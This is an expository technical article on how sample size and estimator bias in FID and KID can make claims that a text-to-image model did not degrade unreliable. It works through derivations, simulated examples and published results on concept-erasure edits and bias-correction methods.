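# Sample size, estimator bias and false claims of no degradation in generative model evaluations

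## What a claim of no degradation says, and the scores it rests on

A text-to-image model produces pictures from written descriptions. Developers often change such a model after training it. They remove its ability to draw something (nudity, a painter's style, a cartoon character), add a safety filter, or compress the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate change to part of what the model does or costs. An intervention can also make the model worse in ways the developers didn't intend, so alongside the main result they usually report a preservation claim, which is the claim that the model's behaviour outside the part meant to change is the same as before.

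A typical claim of no degradation comes from *Obliviate*, in which Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of the image generator Janus-Pro to stop it from producing nudity. On one set of adversarial prompts, a detector found nudity in 55.79% of the original model's images and 1.05% of the edited model's. To check whether the edit had made ordinary images worse, the team generated images for 10,000 samples from MJHQ-30K, a public set of captioned pictures, and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between a set of images and a reference set. The original model scored 12.39 and the edited one 12.31, both reported without a margin of error, and the team concluded that image quality had stayed "at the level of the original model".

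The reasoning is standard in the field. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe the usual check as measuring FID before and after the removal, on captions from COCO (a large collection of everyday photographs), and scoring how well each image matches its caption. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) treats lower FID on other concepts as better preservation of them. Outside concept removal, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, note that researchers accept a new sampling algorithm or a speed-up once it matches or lowers FID. Developers of language models make the same kind of argument from benchmark accuracy.

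There is less agreement on how small a change in score counts as no change. In *Erase but Preserve*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed cartoon characters by swapping parts of the encoded prompt, without changing the model's weights. FID on unrelated COCO captions fell from 33.7 to 33.2, which they call "near-identical" and take as proof of "undiminished normal generation capability". When Shakibania and colleagues removed the Coca-Cola logo from Janus-Pro, FID fell by 0.63, and they describe that as an improvement.

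### Estimates and their errors

The scores 12.39 and 12.31 come from two particular batches of images. The developer wants to know each model's population value, which is the score it would get with unlimited images. An estimator is a rule for turning a finite batch into a guess at that value. The simplest estimator is an average.

Suppose 80% of all the images a model could make match their captions, so the population value is 0.80. An evaluator estimates this value by checking 100 images, marking each one 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and averaging the marks. Benchmark accuracy is the same kind of average. One batch might give 0.77 and the next 0.84. The variance of the estimator is the average squared deviation of such results from their mean over many repetitions of the measurement, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For an average of n independent images, the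 standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single mark, here 0.4. The standard error is therefore 0.04 with 100 images and 0.004 with 10,000.

If the evaluator scores two models on separate batches of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, or about 0.057 with 100 images each. The scores of two equally good models will then differ by 0.05 or more in over a third of comparisons.

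Bias, a separate fault, is the gap between an estimator's average result over many repetitions and the population value. The plain average has no bias, since its results centre on 0.80. If the evaluator instead draws three batches of 100 and reports the best of the three, the results centre on about 0.834, a bias of about 0.034. Running this procedure fifty times would not reveal the bias, because the results would simply cluster around 0.834.

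For an image model, "the whole measurement" includes at least generating new images from new sampling seeds, the random numbers from which generation starts. If the claim is about an editing method rather than one edited copy of a model, the measurement also includes rerunning the edit from a new training seed, which usually makes the standard error larger.

### From pictures to a distance

A picture has no obvious single number to average, so FID and related scores start by passing each picture through a neural network trained for another purpose. Evaluators keep the output of a late layer, a list of numbers called the picture's feature vector. For FID the network is Inception, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and the vector has 2048 entries. A single linear step turns those entries into the classifier's scores for 1008 categories, as Lee and Kim point out, so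 the features hold visual information in a form suited to telling those categories apart. Newer scores use the same arithmetic with different networks. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also use CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. Each network has its own scale, so an FID over CLIP features is not comparable with one over Inception features.

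Ten thousand pictures have now become a cloud of 10,000 points in 2048 dimensions, and the reference set is another cloud. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID as a way to compare the two. They checked it by spoiling real images by degrees, with blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls, and found that the score rose with the damage. FID treats each cloud as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, which its mean and covariance describe completely. The formula is

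FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the reference features, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of the generated features.

The term ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds. It grows if, for example, the generated pictures are on average simpler than the reference pictures. The rest of the formula compares the clouds' shapes. A covariance matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, everywhere else, a measure of how each pair of features varies together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

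With more than one feature, the shape term also depends on the correlations between features, through the matrix square root. For example, two features might each have the same mean and a variance of 1 in both sets, but a correlation of +0.9 in the reference set and −0.9 in the generated set. The shape term is then about 2.26, even though the sets match on each feature separately. FID as a whole is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one Gaussian into the other, which is the interpretation Lee and Kim use.

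In practice evaluators use the plug-in estimator, which puts the sample means and covariances into the population formula. This estimator is biased, and the size of the bias depends on the number of images.

The Gaussian is also a convenience, since Inception's features do not follow one. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) observe in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the features are never negative and that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero. Their alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), is one of a family of distances called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and does not assume that the features follow a particular distribution.

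MMD uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. The evaluator averages the similarity over pairs within the reference set, pairs within the generated set, and mixed pairs with one vector from each set. The squared MMD is the sum of the two within-set averages minus twice the mixed average. If the within-set averages are 5.0 and 5.2 and the mixed average is 4.9, the squared MMD is 0.4. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same population value, so the population value of the squared MMD is 0.

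KID is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and d is the number of entries, 2048. The cube decides what KID can pick up. Writing u for x·y/d and multiplying out gives 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The term in u makes KID respond to differences in the means, the term in u² to differences in variances and covariances, and the term in u³ to third-order differences such as skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. FID ignores skewness altogether. KID also has an unbiased estimator, which FID lacks.

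### What zero means

A population FID of zero means that the generated and reference features have the same mean and covariance. A population KID of zero also requires their third-order moments to match. Neither guarantees that the two distributions are identical. For example, a feature might equal 4 in half of the generated images and 6 in the other half, but follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set. FID and KID on that feature are both exactly zero, even though no generated image has the most common reference value, 5. With some other kernels, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

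Two fresh batches of samples from the same model will have a plug-in FID above zero, while the usual KID estimate between them scatters around zero and can be slightly negative.

Whether a score of zero means that a model is unchanged depends on the reference set. Shakibania and colleagues compared both models with an outside collection of pictures. Zero would mean a match with that collection, so the score that indicates no change is the original model's 12.39. Other evaluators use the original model's own output as the reference. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) does this, so the unedited model has an FID of 0.0, and a model from which one older method has erased 100 celebrities has an FID of 46.1 on COCO captions. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) generates one image per model for each of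 5,000 COCO captions and computes CMMD, an MMD over CLIP features, between the two sets. With this kind of reference, distance from zero directly measures change, though a second batch from the unedited model with new seeds would not score exactly zero.

Two models can have similar FIDs against an outside reference and still be far from each other, however many images are scored, just as two towns can each be twelve kilometres from a third and far apart. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distance does. For scores of 12.39 and 12.31, the inequality allows the FID between the two models' own images to be anything from almost 0 to about 49.4. It reaches the maximum only if the edited model differs from the reference in exactly the opposite direction from the original. Nothing suggests that Janus-Pro is near this extreme, but the two scores alone do not rule it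 out.

### The preservation claim as an argument

Getting from "12.39 before, 12.31 after" to "nothing else changed" takes five premises.

- **Premise 1: The two measured scores are close.** Sometimes there is only one score: Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, read a low FID on COCO captions as realism kept "without degradation", but their tables give no FID for the unedited model.
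- **Premise 2: The estimator errs equally for both models.** An intervention that makes the outputs more or less varied can change the estimator's bias along with them.
- **Premise 3: Random variation is small beside a change that would matter.** If new seeds alone can move the score by as much as real damage would, a small gap may be luck.
- **Premise 4: Close measurements license the conclusion that the population values are close.** This goes wrong when an evaluator takes a failure to find a difference as proof that any difference is small, which is a job for an equivalence test such as TOST (two one-sided tests).
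- **Premise 5: The score tracks the behaviour in question.** The features may not register what changed, or the captions may never touch it, and Li and colleagues themselves concede that most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased ones.

**Conclusion:** Outside the part meant to change, the model behaves as it did before.

The first four premises are supposed to establish that the population values are close, and premise 5 carries the argument from there to behaviour. A line of arithmetic shows how the statistical premises fit together:

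measured difference = population difference + difference in bias + random error

For Janus-Pro the left-hand side is −0.08. Premise 2 sets the difference in bias to zero, and premise 3 makes the random error negligible. Grant both, and the population difference must be about −0.08 as well. Without them, −0.08 is equally what one would see if FID had truly worsened by 1.5 while a bias difference of −1 and a random error of −0.58 covered it up. (These figures are invented; the published pair of scores cannot separate the two cases.)

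Premise 4 would be redundant if evaluators knew that premises 2 and 3 held, but they usually have to argue for both from the same limited data, so the rule they use matters. If they infer no change from the lack of a significant difference, a smaller experiment makes that conclusion easier to reach, because generating fewer images makes a difference of any size harder to detect. Under a sound rule, a small or noisy experiment fails to establish preservation.

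A false premise does not show that the intervention did damage. Janus-Pro may well draw everything except nudity just as it did before, but the two FID values would still be poor evidence for that. Larger samples reduce both the bias of FID and the part of its standard error that comes from sampling images, which makes premises 2 and 3 easier to defend. They do not help with premise 5, because an evaluator who knew both population values exactly would still have to show that Inception features, on those captions, capture the behaviour that users care about.

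## Why FID is biased, and why the bias differs between models

The plug-in estimator overestimates FID on average, and this bias shrinks as the number of images grows. Bińkowski and colleagues showed how slowly it shrinks by comparing the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The two sets contain the same kinds of pictures, so the FID between them should be close to 0. For each sample size n, they drew n images from each set and computed the FID, repeating this 100 times. At n = 10,000, the average FID was still about 8.1 and was still falling as n increased.

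Whether an error like this cancels in the subtraction depends on what the bias consists of. Under premise 2 it cancels, because it is the same before and after an edit.

### Noise in the mean and in the covariance

Assume for now that the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance exactly, so that all the noise comes from the generated images. Many evaluators come close to this because they compute the reference statistics once from a large public dataset and reuse them.

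The mean term is the simpler one. Take a single feature with variance σ². Its average over n images differs from the population mean by a random error, and the square of that error averages σ²/n. The errors themselves average to zero, but FID squares the distance between the two means, so they raise the term on average. If the population means are a distance δ apart, the estimated term averages δ² + σ²/n. Summed over all features, the excess is Tr(Σ₂)/n, the total variance of the generated features divided by the number of images.

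With one feature, the shape term is (σ₁ − σ₂)², which expands to σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂. The usual sample variance, which divides by n − 1, estimates σ₂² without bias. But the last term needs σ₂, which the evaluator estimates by taking the square root of the sample variance. The square root function is concave (its graph bends downwards), so the average of several numbers' square roots is less than the square root of their average. If the true variance is 1 and two batches give 0.5 and 1.5, the estimates average to the correct variance, but their square roots, 0.71 and 1.22, average 0.97. Because FID subtracts 2σ₁σ₂, underestimating σ₂ in that term makes the score too high. For a Gaussian feature, the excess is about σ₁σ₂/(2n).

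The same thing happens to the matrix square root when there are many features. Even if two features are uncorrelated across everything a model could produce, a finite batch will show a small accidental correlation between them, typically about 1/√n for n images, or 0.01 for 10,000. The reference has no matching correlation, so the formula counts this as a difference in shape. Each contribution is tiny, but they add up over the 2,096,128 pairs that 2048 features form.

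Chen and colleagues expand the shape term in powers of the sampling noise. For Gaussian features, averaging the leading terms of their expansion gives

bias ≈ (1/n) × [ Tr(Σ₂) + ½ · (sum of all λᵢ) + (sum over pairs i < j of λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ)) ]

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½, the matrix square root that already appears in FID. If the two clouds of features have the same axes, λᵢ is just the product of their standard deviations along axis i. The first term in the brackets comes from the sample mean, the second from the sample variances, and the third from the accidental correlations.

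The number of pairs grows with the square of d, the number of features, so the third term usually dominates. Chen and colleagues scale the features so that no direction has a variance above 1, and prove that in the worst case the bias is of order d²/n and the variance of the estimate is of order d/n + d²/n². For 2048 features and 50,000 images, these formulas give a bias of 84 and a standard error of 0.2, ignoring constant factors.

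Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the 1/n law without assuming Gaussian features. FID is a smooth function of sample averages, so it can be Taylor-expanded in the sampling noise. The first-order term averages to zero, but the second-order term involves the squared noise, whose average is proportional to 1/n. The bias is therefore K/n plus smaller terms, where K depends on the generator.

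This dependence is a problem for premise 2. Everything in the brackets above involves Σ₂, the covariance of the generated features, so an edit that changes Σ₂ generally changes the bias at any given n.

### A loss of diversity that lowers the score

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the d reference features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0, I). The model's features have the same distribution except that their standard deviation is s, or N(0, s²I). At s = 1 the model is perfect. At s = 0.96 every feature's standard deviation is 4% too low, a mild and uniform loss of diversity that an edit might cause. The population FID is d(1 − s)², which is 3.3 for d = 2048 and s = 0.96.

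All the λᵢ equal s here, and the formula for the bias reduces to

bias ≈ s²d/n + s·d(d + 1)/(4n)

Adding this to the population value gives the average score that an evaluator would see.

| Images | Perfect original (s = 1) | Less diverse edit (s = 0.96) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 105.1 | 104.2 | −0.9 |
| 20,000 | 52.6 | 53.7 | +1.2 |
| 50,000 | 21.0 | 23.5 | +2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.3 | +3.3 |

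The edited model has lost diversity, yet its FID improves when measured with 10,000 images. Its population FID is 3.3 higher than the original model's, but its bias is 4.2 lower, so its measured FID is 0.9 lower on average. The standard error of each score is only about 0.1, so nearly every repetition of the measurement would wrongly show an improvement.

The order flips where the two effects balance, at n = [(d + 1)/4 + 1 + s]/(1 − s), or about 12,900 images. For a loss of 1% instead of 4%, the same expression gives about 51,400. So in this setting the smaller the loss of diversity, the more images an evaluator needs before it raises the score at all. (These figures use only the leading terms of the bias. The later terms add nearly 3 points to both scores at n = 10,000 and move the crossing from 12,900 to about 13,100.)

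Bias can exaggerate a change as well as hide one. If the edit makes every feature vary 4% more, the population FID is again 3.3, but the score at 10,000 images rises from 105.1 to 112.6, an apparent deterioration of 7.5.

The bias is much smaller for real images than in the example. Inception features are correlated and vary by different amounts, so most of their variation lies along a few directions. This reduces the bias because the pair term λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) is small whenever either λ is small. Chen and colleagues measured an average plug-in error of 3.6 at 10,000 images for a set of well-trained ImageNet generators, compared with 105 in the example.

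The reversal also requires the original model to be close to the reference. Suppose the original had s = 0.90, for a population FID of 20.5, and the edit lowered s to 0.86. The population FID would rise by 19.7 and the bias would fall by 4.2, so with 10,000 images the measured FID would still worsen by about 15 points. A text-to-image model compared with an outside collection of photographs may well be far enough from the reference to avoid the reversal. The risk remains when the reference is the original model's own output, because the original then matches the reference by design.

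### Wrong orderings at equal sample sizes

Bińkowski and colleagues had already proved a one-feature version of this reversal. The reference distribution is N(0, 1), and the evaluator draws m samples from each of two models. One model matches the reference exactly, and the other differs only in its standard deviation, which is 1 − 1/m. For every m of 2 or more, the imperfect model gets the lower FID on average.

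Their second example has 2048 features, with every negative value replaced by zero to imitate Inception's output. Model A has a population FID of 1123.0 and model B has 1114.8, so B is better. With 50,000 samples from each, A scored 1133.7 on average and B 1136.2. In 100 repeated evaluations, A's highest score was below B's lowest, so the ranking was wrong every time. The bias was 10.7 for A and 21.4 for B, at the same sample size. With 100,000 samples, both biases roughly halved and the ranking was right in all 100 trials.

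The standard deviations at 50,000 samples were 0.2 and 0.5. An evaluator who used them to judge the scores' reliability would have confidently chosen the wrong model, and a bootstrap interval would not have revealed the error, because it resamples the same images. The distributions are artificial, and no current image model has an FID above 1000, but they show that using 50,000 images, a common choice in published work, does not by itself eliminate the problem.

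Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several trained generators and found nearly straight lines with very different slopes. The slope is K, so the bias did depend on the generator. They acknowledge that most of these generators produce different kinds of pictures and that nobody would compare their scores directly. A fairer comparison is between two DCGANs, an early type of image generator, which they trained separately with the same architecture. Which one had the lower FID depended on N, with a tie at an intermediate value. Using the same N for both therefore did not settle which was better, even though the networks differed only in their training run. An original model and an edited copy are about as similar to each other as these two networks, perhaps more so.

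Bińkowski and colleagues proved that FID has no unbiased estimator. Suppose a model draws each output from N(1, 1) with probability α and from N(0, 1) otherwise, and the reference is N(0, 1). Take any estimator that uses n outputs. Its average result is a weighted sum over all the ways the n outputs could have come from the two distributions, and each weight is a product of n factors, each either α or 1 − α. The average is therefore a polynomial in α of degree at most n.

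The population FID in this case is 2 + α − 2√(1 + α − α²). The square root is not a polynomial in α, so no estimator can be unbiased for every α. The same argument works for any fixed sample size. The argument does not rule out an estimator that is unbiased when the features are exactly Gaussian, but Inception features are not Gaussian. It also allows the bias to be very small, which is the goal of the available corrections.

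### Extrapolating to unlimited images

If the bias is K/N, a plot of FID against 1/N is a straight line whose intercept is the score for unlimited images. Chong and Forsyth call this value FID∞. Their procedure generates one pool of images, usually 50,000, and chooses 15 sample sizes evenly spaced between 5,000 and the full pool. For each size, it shuffles the pool, takes that many images and computes FID. It then fits a line to the 15 scores and takes the intercept as its estimate of FID∞. Each model has its own line, so the method works even when K differs between models.

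They tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, since the FID for unlimited images can't be measured directly. Over 50 runs for each generator, the predictions agreed closely with the measured values. Spacing the sample sizes evenly in N worked better than spacing them evenly in 1/N, which puts most of the points at small, noisy sizes. They also recommend replacing the generator's random input with a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the space more evenly. For BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, this lowered the standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images from 0.056 to 0.042. The gain was smaller for most of the other generators.

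Chen and colleagues give a version that needs only two scores. Split N images into a third and two thirds, compute FID on each part, and take

2 · FID(2N/3) − FID(N/3)

The bias of the first term is 2 × K/(2N/3) = 3K/N, and the bias of the second is K/(N/3) = 3K/N, so they cancel for any K. Using the values in the table above, with N = 30,000, the result up to rounding is 2 × 52.6 − 105.1 = 0 for the perfect model and 2 × 53.7 − 104.2 = 3.3 for the less diverse one. These match the population values and rank the two models correctly.

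The correction looks exact only because the table includes just the leading part of the bias. With the later terms included, the two corrected scores average about −1.5 and 1.9 instead of 0 and 3.3. Their order is still right, but each is roughly 1.5 too low, and one is negative, which a true distance can't be. This kind of extrapolation leaves a bias term of order d³/N², which is far smaller than the original bias when N is large but can still be substantial with thousands of features.

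Chen and colleagues found the same thing in a harsher simulation with 5,000 independent features, 100,000 samples and a population FID of 5. The plug-in estimate averaged 37.9, and FID∞, computed by fitting a line through 15 points, averaged −9.1.

Two remedies in their paper go further. The first cancels more of the bias by fitting a curve instead of a line, adding terms in 1/N² and higher powers of 1/N. It also gives larger subsets more weight because their scores are less noisy. This method is called Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation (VALE), and its order is the number of bias terms it cancels.

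The second is Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD). Much of FID's bias comes from squaring noisy quantities. If a measurement is x plus noise, its square averages x² plus the variance of the noise. But the product of two independent measurements of x averages exactly x², because their noise is unrelated. RTD uses part of the sample, called the pilot, to get a rough estimate of the model's covariance. It then writes the remaining error in the distance as a series of products and estimates each factor in a product from a separate batch of images. The only bias left comes from cutting the series short. In the simulation with 5,000 features, this bias averaged 4.9.

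In theory, for Gaussian features, doubling the number of features multiplies the number of images needed for a fixed accuracy by 4 for the plug-in estimator, about 2.8 for FID∞, about 2.5 for VALE of order 2, and 2 for RTD. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on RTD's rate by more than a constant factor.

They then tried the methods on real generators. They took seven image generators trained on ImageNet, of three different kinds, and made 550,000 images with each. They passed the images through Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. The first 300,000 images from each generator served to compute a stand-in for the population value, and the other 250,000 formed five blocks of 50,000 for testing. For each generator they took the median absolute error over the five blocks, and then averaged over the seven generators. These are the errors against the stand-in that RTD produced:

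| Features and images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| Inception, 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2, 50,000 | 6.94 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| CLIP, 50,000 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Even plain FID∞ removes more than two thirds of the plug-in error in every row. With 10,000 images, VALE of order 2 is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. No method needs more images than the evaluator has already made, and the computation takes at most two seconds.

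Measuring RTD's error against a reference value that RTD itself estimated looks circular, so the team repeated the comparison at 50,000 images with reference values from FID∞ and from the plug-in estimator. With Inception features, RTD had the smallest error each time. The plug-in reference value is the least trustworthy of the three. Even with 300,000 images, it differed from the RTD value by an average of 0.12 for Inception and 1.4 for DINOv2.

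The stand-ins also give some idea of how much bias the literature contains. For six of the seven generators, the published FID is between 0.57 and 0.72 above the RTD value, which is about the size of the plug-in error at 50,000 images. One diffusion model has a published score of 0.97 and an RTD value of 0.33. (The seventh generator's published score is below its RTD value, so differences in set-up must play some part.)

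RTD's error of 101.59 at 10,000 images suggests that it is unsuitable for small samples. The pilot there had about 6,000 images for 2048 features, and such a rough covariance estimate can make the later terms of the series very large. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD at 50,000 images and VALE of order 2 when the number is closer to 10,000.

Every correction of this kind adds some variance. The two-subset formula doubles one noisy score and subtracts another, so to leading order its variance is nine times that of the plug-in estimator on all N images, and its standard error is three times as large. FID∞ reuses one pool for all its subsets, which keeps its variance to about 34% above the plug-in's. Higher-order corrections add more variance. When Chen and colleagues fitted unweighted curves of order 1 to 6, the total error rose sharply beyond order 4 because the extra noise outweighed the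 bias removed.

Their theory also assumes that the reference is known. FID is symmetric in its two sets of images, so noise in the reference inflates it too. In the example above, a reference of 10,000 images would add roughly another 105 points to the perfect model's score, and extrapolating in the number of generated images would not remove them. This matters most to evaluators who compare an edited model with a few thousand outputs of the original. They would have to vary the size of both sets together and extrapolate in that shared size.

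### Does an equal number of images make the comparison fair?

Most evaluators compare models at the same n and expect the bias to cancel, rather than correcting for it. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of scores for generated pathology images, acknowledges that the bias depends on the model and can change a ranking. Its remedy is to match the sample sizes.

Some evidence supports this practice. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares FID at 25,000 and 50,000 images for two ways of sampling from a diffusion model, each at four numbers of steps. The smaller sample raised the score by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over the eight pairs, and left the ranking unchanged. *ScaleErasure* (2026), a method for removing concepts from an image generator, chose its settings with FID on only 500 images. A second evaluation with 10,000 images showed the same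 trends, even though with 500 images and 2048 features the sample covariance shows no variation in more than 1,500 directions.

The ImageNet experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports comparing models at equal n. At 10,000 images, the plug-in error averaged 3.59 across the seven generators, with a standard deviation between generators of only 0.13. Equal n would therefore have cancelled most of the bias in a comparison between any two of them, even though their designs were quite different.

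Repeatable FID scores can still be biased, because repeatability concerns only the scatter of each model's scores around their own average. Bińkowski and colleagues' models A and B had very repeatable scores, but their biases differed. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes an MMD-based score for generated radiology images, found that over ten draws of 100 images, FID's standard deviation was 3.6% of its mean, against 6.7% for the new score. It concludes that FID suits comparisons within one study at a fixed small n, and that the MMD-based score is better for comparisons across studies. The lower scatter doesn't show that FID's bias is the same for every model in a study.

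*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) scores generated medical images separately for small demographic groups, and measured how much FID rose when the sample shrank from 600 images to 50. FID rose in all 32 combinations of group and model, by 14.6% to 49.1%. Some of that range must come from the groups having different scores to begin with, since the same absolute bias is a larger percentage of a smaller score. But the range is still wide for a bias that is supposed to cancel when models are compared.

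Using the same sample size for every model removes most of the bias from the comparison when the models' features have similar covariances, and the remaining bias won't change the ranking if the scores are far enough apart. In the second evaluation of *ScaleErasure*, changing one setting lowered FID from 4.56 to 2.60, and a small difference in bias could hardly affect that trend. Four neighbouring values of another setting gave FIDs of 3.14, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.15, which a small difference in bias could easily reorder.

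A preservation claim rests on scores about as close as those four, so even a small bias that doesn't cancel can be as large as the measured difference. Assuming that the biases cancel is also circular. They are sure to cancel if the edit left the covariance of the features unchanged, but that is part of what the evaluator set out to show.

Janus-Pro's FID, measured with 10,000 images, fell by 0.08 after the edit. Nobody has published the bias for that model and reference set. If it is near the 3.6 that Chen and colleagues found for ImageNet generators, a difference of about 2% between the original model's bias and the edited model's would produce the whole change. The edit was light, so it may well have altered the bias by less than that. Correcting both scores for bias would not establish whether the true FID changed at this sample size, because VALE of order 2, the most accurate method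 at 10,000 images, was still off by 0.14 on average.

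## KID: an unbiased score that can still miss changes

When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 training and test sets using KID instead of FID, the bias disappeared. The average estimate was close to 0 even for very small samples, and with 2,000 images from each set, so was nearly every individual estimate. KID avoids the bias because of which pairs of images its estimator averages over.

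### Leaving out each image's similarity to itself

Write x₁, …, xₘ for the features of the m reference images and y₁, …, yₙ for those of the n generated images. KID uses an estimator that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) gave for MMD in general:

KID estimate = [sum over i ≠ j of k(xᵢ, xⱼ)] / m(m − 1) + [sum over i ≠ j of k(yᵢ, yⱼ)] / n(n − 1) − 2 × [sum over all i, j of k(xᵢ, yⱼ)] / mn

The condition i ≠ j excludes pairs of an image with itself. The population value is an average over pairs of separate images, and an image is on average more similar to itself than to another image. A plug-in estimator would include the n self-pairs and divide by n². This would raise the within-set average by (S − D)/n, where S is the average similarity of a generated image to itself and D is its average similarity to another generated image. The reference set adds a similar error, and the average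 between the two sets has no self-pairs to offset these errors.

With the simplest kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, the excess S − D equals Tr(Σ₂), the total variance of the generated features. The plug-in bias is then Tr(Σ₂)/n, the same as the bias in FID's mean term. So a plug-in KID, like FID, would have a bias that changes with the model.

Suppose a single feature equals +1 or −1 with equal probability in both the reference and the model, so the population KID is 0. The evaluator draws two images from each. KID's kernel gives a similarity of 8 for equal values and 0 for opposite ones.

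| Images drawn | Probability | Plug-in | Unbiased | Unbiased, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each set has one +1 and one −1 | 1/4 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| One set has both values, the other two equal ones | 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four values are equal | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One set is all +1, the other all −1 | 1/8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| **Average** | | **4** | **0** | **2** |

When the two distributions are identical, the unbiased estimator must average 0, so some estimates must be negative to balance those that chance differences between the sets push above 0. Published descriptions often get this wrong. *Negative Binomial Variational Autoencoders for Overdispersed Latent Modeling* (2025) calls KID unbiased but defines it with the plug-in formula, the squared distance between two sample averages, which can never be negative. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for medical data,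 prints the unbiased formula but gives its range as 0 to 1. Estimates can fall below 0, and they can exceed 1 because the cubic kernel has no upper limit.

Some evaluators replace negative estimates with 0 because a distance can't be negative. This reintroduces bias, as the last column shows. *M3-Score* clips its own MMD estimate this way and calls the resulting bias "negligible" when the population value is near zero. The bias is small in absolute terms, but if the population value is 0 and the estimates are roughly normal, clipping adds about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Preservation claims are about differences of that size. Clipping also discards information. *M3-Score* gives a held-out set of real scans a score of 0, and that 0 could stand for any estimate at or below zero. It is better to report the negative number.

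Taking a square root brings bias back as well. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that the unsquared MMD has no unbiased estimator.

The estimator is also unbiased only if the images are independent. Evaluators often give the original and edited models the same captions and compare the two sets of output directly. The mixed average then contains n pairs that share a caption. The images in these pairs are more similar than unrelated images, so the estimate is slightly too low on average, by an amount proportional to 1/n. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland, 2019) includes a version of the estimator that drops the mixed pairs with matching indices. If the images are indexed by caption and each caption appears once, this removes the error.

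With independent images and no clipping, the difference in KID's bias between two models is zero, however the edit changed the covariance of the features. Premise 2 therefore holds for KID without the argument that FID needs. Premises 3, 4 and 5 don't concern bias, so an evaluator who switches from FID to KID still has to defend them.

### Error bars near zero

Premise 3 needs the random error to be small, and KID's random error behaves unusually when two distributions are nearly the same. Sutherland gives the exact variance for the version of the estimator without matching pairs, with n independent images in each set:

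variance = [4(n − 2) / n(n − 1)] × ζ₁ + [2 / n(n − 1)] × ζ₂

Both constants are defined using pairs made of one reference image and one generated image. Any two pairs contribute a quantity h to the estimate. This quantity is the similarity between their reference images plus the similarity between their generated images, minus the two similarities between one pair's reference image and the other pair's generated image. ζ₂ is the variance of h over random choices of both pairs. ζ₁ is the variance that remains after averaging h over the second pair, so it measures how much one pair can shift the estimate by itself.

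If the two distributions are identical, every image is on average equally similar to the reference and generated images. Averaging h over the second pair then gives 0 for any first pair, so ζ₁ is 0. Only the ζ₂ term is left, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/n. If the distributions differ, ζ₁ is normally positive and its term dominates for large n, so the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n.

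For one feature with standard deviation 1 in both sets and the kernel x·y, the squared MMD is the squared difference in means. With 1,000 images in each set, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0028 if the means are equal and 0.045 if they differ by 0.5. Using 100 times as many images divides the first figure by 100 but the second by only 10.

The distribution of the estimate also changes shape, from approximately normal when the means differ to roughly that of (2/n)(Z² − 1) when they are equal, where Z is a standard normal variable. In the equal case, the estimate is negative 68% of the time, almost never falls below −2/n, and has a long upper tail. It exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 3.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a normal variable. A symmetric error bar would therefore extend too far below the mean and not far enough above it.

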